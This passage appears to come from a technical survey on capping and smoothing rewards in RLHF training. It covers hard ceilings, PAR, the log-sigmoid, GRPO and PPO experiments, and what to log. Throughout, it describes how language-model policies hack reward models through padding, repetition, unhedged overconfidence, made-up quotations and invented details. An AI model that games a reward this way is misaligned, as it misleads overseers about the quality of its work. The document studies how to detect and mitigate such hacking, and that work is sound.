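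| With raw step rewards, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With standardised step rewards, after two epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| With standardised step rewards, after five epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Training on raw step rewards left the model far worse than it was before training, and standardising the rewards only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta each prevented the collapse but added little beyond that. The best combination beat the plain correctness reward by 0.86 points in greedy accuracy, but each figure has a sampling error of around 0.65 points on a test of 5,000 problems. The combination raised greedy accuracy on MATH by 0.22 to 0.86 points in five of six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and lowered it by 0.42 points in the sixth.

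Two simpler remedies were also tested on artificially padded solutions: subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, and dividing the rewards by the number of steps. Under either one, a solution with enough repetition could still score above the original.

These experiments date from 2024, but the same problem arises in later methods. In *Cliff* (2026), a judge looks for the first mistake in a wrong solution, and the text before the mistake can earn partial credit. Each token of a correct solution gets an advantage of A − b, where b is a small offset, and each token before the first mistake in a wrong one gets λA − b. If λA − b is zero or less, a wrong solution can't gain by lengthening its valid part. Clip follows the same principle, that an extra unit of text should never produce a net gain. With b at about 0.05, keeping λA − b at or below zero requires a very small λ, and *Cliff*'s main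 experiments set λ to 0.

That safety has a drawback. *Cliff* notes that a longer valid part is a hack only if the extra text is padding or repetition. If the extra text is real reasoning that gets further before going wrong, it deserves credit. The formula scores both the same way, so only the judge can distinguish them.

A reward model that scores a whole answer once doesn't have the counting problem, since the total can't exceed c. The problem returns if a developer adds up capped scores across the replies in a conversation that the policy can prolong. A reply that asks an unnecessary question would then earn its own reward, much like an empty step.

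### A length penalty that moved the problem

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a remedy applied to the scores of whole answers can shift optimisation from one flaw to another, although the remedy was a length penalty, not a cap. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the third model in the RM-Bench table. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward model's score and ran each setting with four random seeds.

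| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and more often wrong on open-ended questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Reinforcement learning without the penalty caused neither problem. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shortening answers removes hedges first, and that reward models already score unhedged answers higher.

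The researchers didn't test whether the policy was earning more reward through confident wording, and the interval for the 41 percent figure is wide, from 29 to 52 percent. A length penalty also punishes one feature, whereas a cap only stops giving extra reward for scores above a threshold. The experiment shows that optimisation can move to another flaw, but not how often this happens under a cap.

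The reward model had other flaws that the policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit that tested 17 candidate features on the same reward model by making small changes to answers while keeping their length constant. Ten of the features raised the reward model's score even though a strong language model acting as judge rated the answers worse. These included triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details. The auditors caution that a policy won't necessarily learn a bias just because the reward model has it.

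### What a direct test would measure

A researcher could test whether a cap stops hacking or shifts it to exploits that score at or just under the ceiling by training several policies against the same reward model with different ceilings and recording the raw scores of their answers. If hacking shifts, many raw scores should be at or just under each policy's ceiling. Successful training produces the same pattern, so the researcher also needs an independent measure of answer quality.

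The most useful comparison is between answers from the trained policy and the reference model that have similar raw scores. In the four-answer example, 83 percent of the reference model's answers that score between 4 and 5 are good, and the rest are padded. After training with c = 5 at β = 0.2, only 5 percent of the trained policy's answers in that range are good.

Measuring quality within the range isn't enough, though. With c = 4, 83 percent of answers in the range are still good after training, but padded answers have risen from 2 to 17 percent of everything the policy writes. The test therefore also needs to measure the overall frequency of features such as length, flattery and unjustified confidence. Rewriting the answers just under c without the suspected feature, then scoring them again, would show how many depended on it to score that high. Reber and colleagues' double rewrite would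 help separate the feature's effect from the effect of general tidying during rewriting.

Measurements on a fixed set of answers can't replace this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that the same reward model and correction can lead to a better policy from one reference model and a worse one from another, even when the results on any such benchmark are identical. This holds even if the benchmark includes perfect quality labels, because its answers may not resemble what the trained policy writes. Among 30 published works on reducing reward bias, they found none that reported enough about the trained policy to rule out a shift to another bias.

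It isn't clear whether anyone has run the full test on a capped reward model for whole answers. Fu and colleagues came close with PPO experiments that varied the ceiling. They found that a lower ceiling reduced hacking, but they compared overall win rates. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applied min(r, B), with B as the ceiling, to methods that use the reward to steer a model's output during generation. Capping reduced hacking there too, but it also gave acceptable answers the same score as better ones, and the results were sometimes worse than with the original reward. Overall figures like these could improve either because exploits disappeared or because milder ones replaced them.

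The rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues offer indirect evidence of a shift toward exploits that score within the ceiling. Rubric scores have a maximum, but with the weaker grader, a growing share of the policy's new credits still came from grading errors.

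## Smooth ceilings in place of hard ones

A smooth ceiling flattens high scores gradually instead of cutting them off at c. Fu and colleagues propose one under the name Preference as Reward, or PAR. For each prompt, the training program takes an answer from the reference model and scores it with the same reward model. If the policy's answer scores r and the reference answer scores r_ref, the policy receives

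σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward is thus the reward model's own estimate of the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference answer, so it can't exceed 1. With several reference answers, the program averages the results.

### How quickly the curve flattens

The slope of a reward curve is how much reward one more point of score adds. A hard cap has a slope of 1 below the ceiling and 0 above it. PAR's slope is s(1 − s), where s is the reward. The last column of the table gives β divided by this slope, where β = 0.005 is the KL weight that Fu and colleagues list for their runs. For small differences in score, PAR has the same effect on the best policy as unshaped scores with the larger KL weight in that column.

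| r − r_ref | PAR reward | PAR slope | Slope of a hard cap at 5 | Equivalent KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0 | 15 |

PAR keeps the reward model's ranking, because a higher score always earns a higher reward. But the differences near the top are tiny. At β = 0.005, going from 4 to 8 points above the reference answer multiplies an answer's odds under the best policy by 34, while going from 8 to 12 multiplies them by only 1.07.

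In the earlier three-answer example, the ordinary answer scored 1, the good one 4 and the exploit 12. If the reference answers come from the reference model, nine in ten are the ordinary answer. PAR's average reward is then 0.45 higher for the good answer than for the ordinary one, and 0.09 higher for the exploit than for the good answer. The exploit's extra reward is about a fifth of the good answer's gain over the ordinary one, compared with a third under a hard ceiling of 5 and zero under a ceiling of 4.

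Since PAR's rewards are smaller, a fair comparison needs a smaller β. At about β = 0.03, PAR produces the same preference for the good answer over the ordinary one as a ceiling of 5 does at β = 0.2. The exploit's share is then 2 percent under PAR, compared with 13 percent under the ceiling of 5 and 0.1 percent under the ceiling of 4. The smooth curve therefore limits the exploit better than a misplaced hard ceiling, but not as well as a correctly placed one.

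At β = 0.005, however, the exploit would take nearly all the probability even under PAR, because it still ranks first and the penalty is too weak to offset its small lead. PAR mainly delays reward hacking. Fu and colleagues concede in the January 2026 version of their paper that it is unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

The flat top also weakens any deduction made before the curve is applied. Fu and colleagues subtract 0.01 points from the score for each token beyond 300. If an answer 8 points above its reference grows by another 300 tokens, it loses 3 points of score but only about 0.006 of its PAR reward. To keep a length penalty effective on high-scoring answers, a developer would have to subtract it after applying the curve.

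### A separate ceiling for each prompt

Subtracting r_ref, or centring, removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training can add to all of a prompt's scores. In the earlier example, a fixed ceiling of 5 left one prompt's scores of 2, 3 and 4 unchanged but reduced another's scores of 6, 7 and 8 to 5. With reference scores of 3 and 7, PAR gives both prompts rewards of 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73. The reward reaches 0.95 at a score of 6 on the first prompt and 10 on the second, so each prompt in effect has its own ceiling.

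Centring also starts training on the steepest part of the curve. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so its centred scores start near zero. Without centring, training on a prompt whose ordinary answers score 6 would start at a slope of 0.0025, a hundredth of the slope at zero.

Fu and colleagues compared centred and uncentred versions of several S-shaped curves, including the hyperbolic tangent, and the centred versions reached higher win rates. They attribute this to the centred curves' steep start, but the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of removing per-prompt offsets, which could equally explain the result.

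One reference answer per prompt was enough. PPO runs with one to ten reference answers progressed similarly, while a plain sigmoid with no reference answer did much worse. Centring therefore requires generating and scoring one extra answer per prompt. Centring and smoothing are separate choices, so a developer could also centre a hard cap by using min(r − r_ref, c).

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had already tested centring and a different curve separately. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The curve alone, with a fixed reference score of zero, did worse than unshaped rewards. They attribute this to the fixed reference, which has no consistent meaning across prompts and, if too low, saturates the reward before the policy has learned much.

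### The log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues derive their curve from a definition of a good answer, namely one that people would prefer to a chosen reference answer. The reward model puts the probability of this at σ(r − r_ref). They want the policy to match the reference model conditioned on giving a good answer, which means

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · σ(r(y) − r_ref).

At β = 1, the best policy under a KL penalty takes this form if the reward is

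u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

A smaller β favours good answers more strongly. The resulting policy is a softer version of the capped policy with a vanishing penalty, which conditions the reference model on reaching the ceiling. It has a similar guarantee that, at β = 1, no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model, where q is the chance that an answer from the reference model is good in this sense.

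Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. Their raw scores differ by 2.3 points, so at β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by 10. The log-sigmoid and PAR each multiply those odds by 1.01.

Well above the reference score, the two curves are almost the same, apart from a constant. Four points below the reference score, the log-sigmoid still has a slope of 0.98, while PAR's has fallen to 0.018. The log-sigmoid therefore still rewards the policy for improving its worst answers, but its rewards have no lower limit.

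The flattening also helps when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of being good on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while a second answer has a 45 percent chance on one and 99 percent on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. With log-sigmoid rewards at β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the balanced answer relative to the second by 1.8, because a surplus on one property no longer makes up for a failure on the other.

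Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they based it on variations of "I can't answer that". At every KL divergence from the starting model, training with the log-sigmoid gave a higher win rate than training with raw rewards. Policies trained with the log-sigmoid also relied less on two shortcuts that raw rewards encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

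Comparing policies at equal divergence matters because a flattening curve reduces the reward relative to the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues had to lower the penalty's weight to reach the same divergence as with raw rewards. Had they kept the same weight, the log-sigmoid policy would have stayed closer to the starting model, and that alone could have produced some of its advantage.

### Results with PPO

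Fu and colleagues compared several ways of reshaping the reward in PPO runs with Gemma2-2B. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user instructions. A win rate of 50 percent means no improvement, and the length control corrects for judges' preference for long answers. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set during the epoch.

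| Reward | Formula | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Standardised | (r − mean) / standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile) | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Minmax | (r − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum in the formulas are running values, which the program updates during training.

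By the end of the epoch, the unshaped policy had collapsed, while PAR's policy was still near its best. At their best checkpoints, all five policies were within about three points of each other, and PAR was slightly behind the unshaped reward. Fu and colleagues list PAR's failure to improve peak performance as a limitation. PAR gives a developer a longer period in which to stop training without losing quality. A developer who checks each checkpoint with a trustworthy independent judge could have stopped the unshaped run at 70.5 percent.

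Fu and colleagues also trained PAR, Minmax and WARM for two epochs. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, had reached 60.7 percent after one epoch. Only PAR kept a high win rate throughout the longer runs.

The log-sigmoid can't exceed zero, so its 47.6 percent shows that an upper limit on the reward isn't enough. The log-sigmoid isn't necessarily a bad curve, since it had the best checkpoint in the table, and Wang and colleagues obtained good results with it by trying many KL weights. Two differences from PAR could explain its later decline. The log-sigmoid's reference score is the 85th percentile instead of a typical answer's score, so it flattens later, and its rewards have no lower limit.

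Another curve, which Fu and colleagues call slow-grow-fast-converge, also had limits at both ends but still failed. Its formula is σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the centred score. It rises from 0 to 1 like PAR, but its slope at zero is only 0.0004. About 91 percent of its reward comes from moving from 2 to 4 points above the reference answer, compared with 10 percent under PAR. The win rate started lower than PAR's, and the policy later hacked the reward. The reward model's predictions become less reliable above a predicted win rate of about 80 percent, and at 2 points the prediction is already 88 percent, so the curve concentrated its reward in the less reliable range.

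Fu and colleagues conclude that the reward should have a limit, rise quickly at first and then converge gradually. They say they don't fully understand how the speed of either phase affects training.

### A steadier critic or a weaker incentive?

Besides reducing the reward for chasing high scores, PAR may help by making returns easier for PPO's critic to predict. The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the returns. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the returns more variable and harder for the critic to learn. Poor predictions produce erratic advantages and overly aggressive policy updates. In their plots, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR than with unshaped rewards.

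A smaller loss is weak evidence by itself, because the loss depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing every reward by 10 would divide the squared error by 100, even if the critic's predictions were no more accurate relative to the rewards.

The paper's two theorems don't settle the question either. The first bounds the variance of returns by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. This bound is finite only for γ below 1, and the experiments used γ = 1. Even then, a final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, not counting the KL terms. But this also holds for the late-saturating curve that the policy hacked, so bounded rewards can't be the whole explanation.

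The second theorem proves that the sigmoid gives the least noisy policy gradient within a class of rewards that all average σ(r − r_ref) for each answer. For example, using σ(r − r_ref) itself as the reward gives a less noisy gradient than randomly assigning a reward of 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Hard caps, Minmax and the log-sigmoid have different averages, so the theorem doesn't establish whether PAR is less noisy than they are.

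Critics can ruin PPO on their own. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examines tasks that require a long chain of thought, or written-out reasoning. PPO failed on these tasks under two common practices: starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, and using a standard setting for estimating advantages. The paper traces the failure to biases in the critic. Fu and colleagues followed both practices, but the symptoms differed. Answers became much shorter in the reasoning tasks, whereas PPO without reward shaping more than doubled the average answer length on Gemma2-2B.

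Minmax rescales scores linearly, so it doesn't flatten near the top, yet it achieved most of PAR's result after one epoch. Flattening therefore can't explain most of the difference between 0.1 and 70.8 percent. Minmax makes the critic's targets smaller, but it also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. If scores range over 16 points, Minmax divides them by 16, which has the same effect on the best policy as raising β from 0.005 to 0.08. In separate runs without reshaping, Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also increased the win rate.

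Standardising the reward is also a linear transformation, and the run that used it collapsed. Standardised rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, so they were probably several times larger than Minmax's and outweighed the penalty more easily.

A cleaner experiment would divide both the unshaped reward and β by the same number, which would shrink the critic's targets without changing the best policy. If the hacking stopped, the critic would be the likely cause. If it continued, the relative strength of the KL penalty and the shape of the curve would be better explanations. The two-epoch runs already suggest that the shape eventually matters, since PAR kept its win rate after Minmax lost its own.

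### PAR under GRPO

GRPO provides another test because it has no critic. It also standardises rewards, which cancels any linear transformation, so Minmax has no effect except through changes in its running limits. Standardisation keeps the curved shape of PAR's transformation but removes its small scale.

The next table applies PAR to the eight scores from the earlier GRPO example, with a reference answer that scores 0.

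| Proxy score | PAR reward | Advantage, unshaped | Advantage, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.9852 | −0.91 | −2.06 |
| 4.6 | 0.9900 | −0.74 | −1.03 |
| 5.1 | 0.9939 | −0.52 | −0.21 |
| 5.5 | 0.9959 | −0.35 | +0.22 |
| 5.8 | 0.9970 | −0.22 | +0.44 |
| 6.3 | 0.9982 | 0.00 | +0.69 |
| 6.9 | 0.9990 | +0.26 | +0.87 |
| 12 | 1.0000 | +2.47 | +1.08 |

The PAR rewards differ by less than 0.015, but GRPO rescales them to full-sized advantages. The outlier's share of the positive advantage falls from about 90 percent to 33 percent, compared with 17 percent under a hard ceiling of 5. A hard ceiling of 4 would tie all eight answers and stop the update, whereas PAR keeps training the policy on the differences between them, whether or not those differences are reliable.

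The small differences that a smooth ceiling leaves between high scores can do harm. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's standardised update for a prompt has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division by the standard deviation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and made the answers slightly more varied. These runs used unshaped scores, but the same change would stop the update from magnifying PAR's small differences.

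In Fu and colleagues' first GRPO runs, with Gemma2-2B, the policy didn't hack the reward even without reshaping. The win rate declined late in training, but so did the proxy score. Before the decline, PAR did slightly better than the unshaped reward. They suggest that training was stable because GRPO has no critic.

Another feature of GRPO could explain its stability just as well. In a group of n answers, no standardised advantage can exceed √(n − 1). These runs used groups of five, so even an answer that scores 60 can't get an advantage above 2, however poor the others are. Because GRPO already limits the influence of outliers within each group, its stability doesn't show that the critic caused the instability under PPO.

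A later version of the paper covers more models and adds A2C (advantage actor-critic), which has a critic like PPO but doesn't clip the probability ratio. The GRPO results in this version fit the critic explanation less well. GRPO has no critic, but with Llama3.1-8B the win rate still fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 under the unshaped reward. It ended near 0.62 under PAR, so the curve helped even without a critic to steady. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward did better than PAR by about 0.03, so the benefit under GRPO varies with the model.

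Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also study reward hacking in training without a critic, using Dr. GRPO. They assume that hacking often happens because reward model errors flip the sign of an advantage, so that training makes a bad answer more likely instead of less. Their method gives less weight to answers whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's final layer. It had a higher win rate than the alternatives in most of their tests.

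In the eight-answer table, the answers scoring 5.5 and 5.8 have negative advantages without reshaping and positive ones under PAR. If the outlier is an exploit, PAR has corrected both signs, though it still rewards the exploit most.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *GEOALIGN*, used PAR as a comparison method in GRPO experiments. On dialogue prompts, an AI judge's average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.835 with plain GRPO to 0.849 with PAR for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.867 to 0.876 for Qwen3-4B. On mathematics, scored out of 100, PAR was 0.5 points below plain GRPO with the smaller model and 0.2 points above it with the larger one. These differences are probably noise, because the mathematics rewards were either 0 or 1. PAR's sigmoid changes those two values, but GRPO's standardisation then produces the same advantages as it would without the sigmoid.

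The dialogue result may also be weak evidence about the curve's effect. The reward model, ArmoRM, gave average scores of only 0.05 before training and 0.08 after it. Within 0.2 points of zero, the sigmoid's slope changes by about 1 percent, so the curve is practically a straight line, and GRPO's normalization cancels linear rescaling. Unless Zhou and colleagues enlarged the scores first, PAR would have changed the advantages very little. PAR assumes scores on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a gap of a few points means one response is almost certain to be preferred. Scores in different units need rescaling before PAR can act as a ceiling.

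## Choosing a ceiling and checking whether it works

Hard ceilings depend on the reward model's units too. A ceiling of 5 would never affect ArmoRM's scores in the dialogue runs above, which averaged less than 0.1. Even similar reward models can differ. Fu and colleagues ran A2C without reshaping on one preference dataset, using reward models built from Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B. With the smaller model, the win rate fell while the average score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5. With the larger one, the average score stopped reflecting any improvement at only about 3.1, and the policy collapsed soon afterwards. A ceiling of 5 might have limited the damage in the first run, but most answers in the second would probably never have reached it.

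The same score can also mean different things on different prompts. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a manual page for the training library TRL, shows two sample summaries of Reddit posts. One, about being in love with a friend, scores 3.92, and the other, about taking revenge for a loud television, scores 6.84. Both are plain and readable. A ceiling of 5 would take almost two points off the second, although nothing about it looks like an exploit.

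### Defaults in training software

DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF code, has a setting called clip_reward_value that clips the score to between minus and plus the chosen value. The function, quoted in CZH-THU's bug report *Compute_rewards in PPO*, does not clip the KL penalty.

OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* gives a default clipping range of −10 to 10, which the library applies to raw scores before it computes advantages. The library can also normalise scores by their running mean and standard deviation. A limit of 10 would almost never affect scores with a standard deviation of 1.

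TRL has no default ceiling. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* for version 0.11.0 lists a score_clip option, which is off by default. The current PPO settings no longer include it, so developers have to cap scores in the reward model's own code. Comparing OpenRLHF and TRL at their default settings therefore means comparing a run capped at 10 with an uncapped one.

### Where to put the ceiling

**A fixed ceiling** needs no extra samples, but finding a good value takes several training runs, and the search has to be repeated for each new reward model. *ODIN* reports that some clip values beat unclipped training, while a clip at ±1 could hold back learning because it removed the reward for better answers. That result came from ReMax, an algorithm that uses the reward of the policy's most likely answer as its baseline.

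A ceiling set at a quantile of the reference model's scores adjusts to the reward model's scale. The developer samples a few thousand answers from the reference model across many prompts, scores them with the reward model and sets the ceiling at, say, the 90th percentile. This takes little compute because the reference model doesn't change during training, so the answers only need to be sampled and scored once.

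The weakness is that even if 10 percent of answers reach the ceiling overall, the share can vary widely between prompts. Suppose scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 2. The pooled 90th percentile is then about 2.9 points above the overall average. On a prompt with average scores, only 0.2 percent of the reference model's answers reach it, so the 1/q bound allows an exploit to become about 480 times as common, instead of 10 times. On a prompt whose average is 4 points higher, 87 percent of answers start at the ceiling, which leaves little room for training to improve the reward.

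**A quantile for each prompt** removes this problem by keeping q about the same across prompts, as a quantilizer does, but the quantile is hard to estimate from few samples. If the ceiling is the highest of ten reference scores, q averages about 9 percent, but 90 percent of the time it falls between 0.5 and 26 percent. The bound then ranges from about 4 to nearly 200. Using the tenth-highest of 100 scores narrows q to between about 5.5 and 15 percent. Fu and colleagues' first experiments had about 33,000 training examples, so even ten reference answers per prompt would add about 330,000 samples, ten times what PPO draws in one epoch. For their version of the log-sigmoid, they instead fit a bell curve to each prompt's reference scores and use its 85th percentile, which is less noisy but wrong if the scores are skewed.

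A quantile also measures an answer's rank rather than its quality. If the reference model handles a prompt badly, its top tenth may still be poor, and the policy earns no extra reward for doing better. If padding puts answers in the top tenth, padded answers get the full reward. Checking that sound answers can reach the ceiling still requires reading some of them.

The quantile must come from the frozen reference model. A ceiling based on the policy's own recent scores rises with them. Fu and colleagues clipped scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean, and that run ended with a win rate of zero.

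The most direct method is to set the ceiling where higher scores no longer bring more wins with an independent judge. The developer trains a pilot policy, groups its answers by score, and has the judge compare them with reference answers. Fu and colleagues' calibration results would suggest looking at about 1.4 points above the reference answer, where the predicted win rate is 80 percent. The pilot matters because the reference model rarely produces the exploits that emerge during training.

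This method needs a trustworthy judge and many comparisons. In Fu and colleagues' study, two authors judged 200 pairs of answers. They agreed with each other 78 percent of the time and with the AI judge, GPT-5-nano, nearly as often, about 75 percent of the time. We can learn little from these rates about exploits that fool both the judge and the reward model, such as extra length. A later policy may also find exploits that the pilot didn't, at scores below the chosen ceiling.

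### What to log

The most important number to log is the raw score, before the cap. If the developer caps scores inside the reward function, the trainer receives only the capped values and its logs won't show anything above c. OpenRLHF lets a custom reward function return extra values for logging, so the function can return the capped score for training and the raw score for the logs. A few extreme answers barely move the average raw score, so the 99th percentile or the maximum will show them sooner.

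The same function can log the share of answers at the ceiling. In GRPO, the share of groups whose answers all get the same reward is a separate measure, since it depends on how unevenly prompts saturate. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* lists it as `frac_reward_zero_std`. With a continuous reward model, exact ties below the ceiling are very rare, so nearly all tied groups are saturated. Under a smooth ceiling, this metric stays near zero even when the differences between answers have become tiny, so the developer should log the spread within each group instead. TRL's `reward_std` doesn't work for this because it covers the whole batch, and it can stay large even when every group is tied if some groups tie at the ceiling and others score lower.

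In TRL, completions/clipped_ratio is the share of answers cut off at the length limit, and the clip_ratio metrics concern changes in token probabilities. Despite their names, none of these metrics measures how many rewards the cap has changed.

TRL's GRPO trainer logs the KL divergence only if β is raised above its default of zero. A capped run needs a positive β anyway to choose among tied answers. The developer can then compare the logged divergence with the 1/q bound. If a tenth of the reference model's answers reach the ceiling on every prompt, the limit is 2.3 nats. A policy at 15 nats has moved much further than the capped reward justifies and may have collapsed onto a few of the tied answers. When q varies, the limit is the average of log(1/q) over prompts. The comparison works only if the logged figure is the total for a whole answer, not an average per token.

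Length is easy to log and often rises with reward hacking. *ODIN* therefore compares policies' judged results at similar answer lengths. Its "win score" is 50 plus 100 times the fraction of comparisons won minus the fraction lost, so a policy that wins 60 percent and loses 40 percent scores 70, compared with an ordinary win rate of 60 percent.

The judge that measures the win rate should see each pair of answers in both orders, as in Fu and colleagues' tests, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Fu and colleagues used 256 test prompts. At a win rate of 70 percent, that gives a standard error of about 3 points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two checkpoints may be noise.

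The size of the gradient may give an earlier warning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show a run on school mathematics in which the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit an AI judge. A cap makes this signal harder to read, because saturation shrinks the gradient and could hide the increase.

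### Three patterns in the logs

**The raw score keeps rising past the cap.** Some rise is normal. If a prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 1, their average must reach about 7.3 before 99 percent of them exceed a ceiling of 5. What the policy learns on one prompt also carries over to others, so a feature that raises weak answers to the ceiling on one prompt can raise strong answers above it on another.

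A continued rise in the uncapped score after almost every answer has reached the ceiling is more suspicious. The developer should first check that the program trains on the capped score. If it does, the judge should then compare the highest-scoring answers with others that also reached the ceiling. A falling win rate would mean that the policy is drifting into exploits even though higher scores bring it no extra reward. Smooth ceilings can also produce this pattern, as PAR did in Fu and colleagues' GRPO run with Llama3.1-8B.

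**The score is flat but length is rising.** If only the capped score is flat, padding may still be helping the weakest answers reach the ceiling. It may also provide a safety margin, since answers vary in quality and fewer fall below the ceiling if padding raises all their scores. Rescoring a sample of answers without the padding would show whether it affects their scores.

If the raw score is flat as well, the reward model may not be causing the rise in length. According to Hugging Face's GRPO manual, the original GRPO loss divides each answer's contribution by its length, which penalises long bad answers too little per token. TRL offers a loss that divides by a constant instead. If length stops rising after the developer switches to it, the original loss was probably the cause, and moving the ceiling wouldn't have helped.

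**The capped score is flat but the win rate is rising.** This is the most encouraging pattern, and what to do next depends on the raw score. If the raw score is also rising, the reward model may still be distinguishing good answers from better ones above the cap, so a higher ceiling is worth testing. If the raw score is flat, the KL penalty may be removing padding or odd phrasing that the policy picked up earlier, and a higher ceiling could bring them back. The developer should also compare win rates among answers of similar length, in case the judge prefers longer ones.

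### Stopping when the reward levels off

Fu and colleagues suggest using the reward curve to decide when to stop training. Under PAR, the training reward rises and then levels off, and in their experiments the win rate was still high when the reward began to level off. The trainer already records the reward, so checking it takes much less work than having a judge assess every checkpoint.

The method relies on the reward levelling off before hacking starts. In the A2C run with Gemma2-2B, the win rate began to fall at an average score of about 4.5. With a ceiling of 8, the capped reward could have kept rising well past that point, and the developer would have continued training. A reward can also level off because the policy is stuck on mediocre answers, so a plateau well below the ceiling is not evidence of success. Testing a few checkpoints around the plateau with a judge would catch both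 problems.

Advice for uncapped training can mislead in a capped run. Hugging Face's PPO manual says the total reward (the score minus the KL penalty) should keep going up if training is working. In a capped run it should eventually level off, and raising the ceiling to push it up again may restart the hacking.

### Training towards a target score

A cap gives the policy no extra reward for scores above c, whereas constrained training pushes the score back down. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) train the policy to reach the score at which quality starts to fall, which they call the proxy point, and to stay there.

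They tested this by training GPT-2 to predict the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how much the model's reply overlapped with the reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human judgement. To find the proxy points, they trained on each reward separately without a KL penalty and recorded the reward value at which this average peaked. The best pair of targets differed from the two values found separately because the rewards were correlated.

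The main version of the method, ξ-PPO, works as follows.

1. The program compares the policy's average score on each reward with its target.
2. If the score is too low, the program increases that reward's weight. If it is too high, the program reduces the weight, which can become negative.
3. The program updates the policy using the weighted rewards together with a reward for staying close to the starting model.

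With a negative weight, a higher score counts against the policy. Another version, μ-PPO, never lets the weight fall below zero, so it stops rewarding a score that has passed its target but doesn't push it down, which is closer to a cap. Its intent score continued to rise past the target, which shows that a score can keep rising after training stops rewarding it directly. μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO, though both beat ordinary PPO.

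The target still has to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered the targets by 10 percent, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. Raising them by 10 percent made the policy overoptimise the rewards and also gave worse results. The range of workable targets in this small task was narrow, and finding them took ten runs. A search method that adjusted the targets during a single, longer run also worked well, but it had to query the quality measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a reward model based on a language model, but it too finds the target by comparing scores with a "gold" model that stands in for true quality.

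Constrained training controls the policy's average score, while a cap limits the score of each answer, a difference that matters for rare exploits. In the earlier three-answer example, the ordinary answer scored 1, the good one 4 and the exploit 12. Among policies with an average score of 4, the one closest to the reference model gives the ordinary and good answers about 42 percent of the time each and the exploit about 16 percent. This is also the optimal policy for uncapped training at β = 1.35, so the constraint in effect only chooses the KL weight. A ceiling of 4 keeps the exploit at 0.1 percent. However, the constraint works better against gradual padding of every answer, because it pushes the average score back down in cases where a cap would not.

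### When the reward model needs new data

Neither method corrects the reward model. The direct way to fix its errors is to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and repeat this as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues note that this can be costly.

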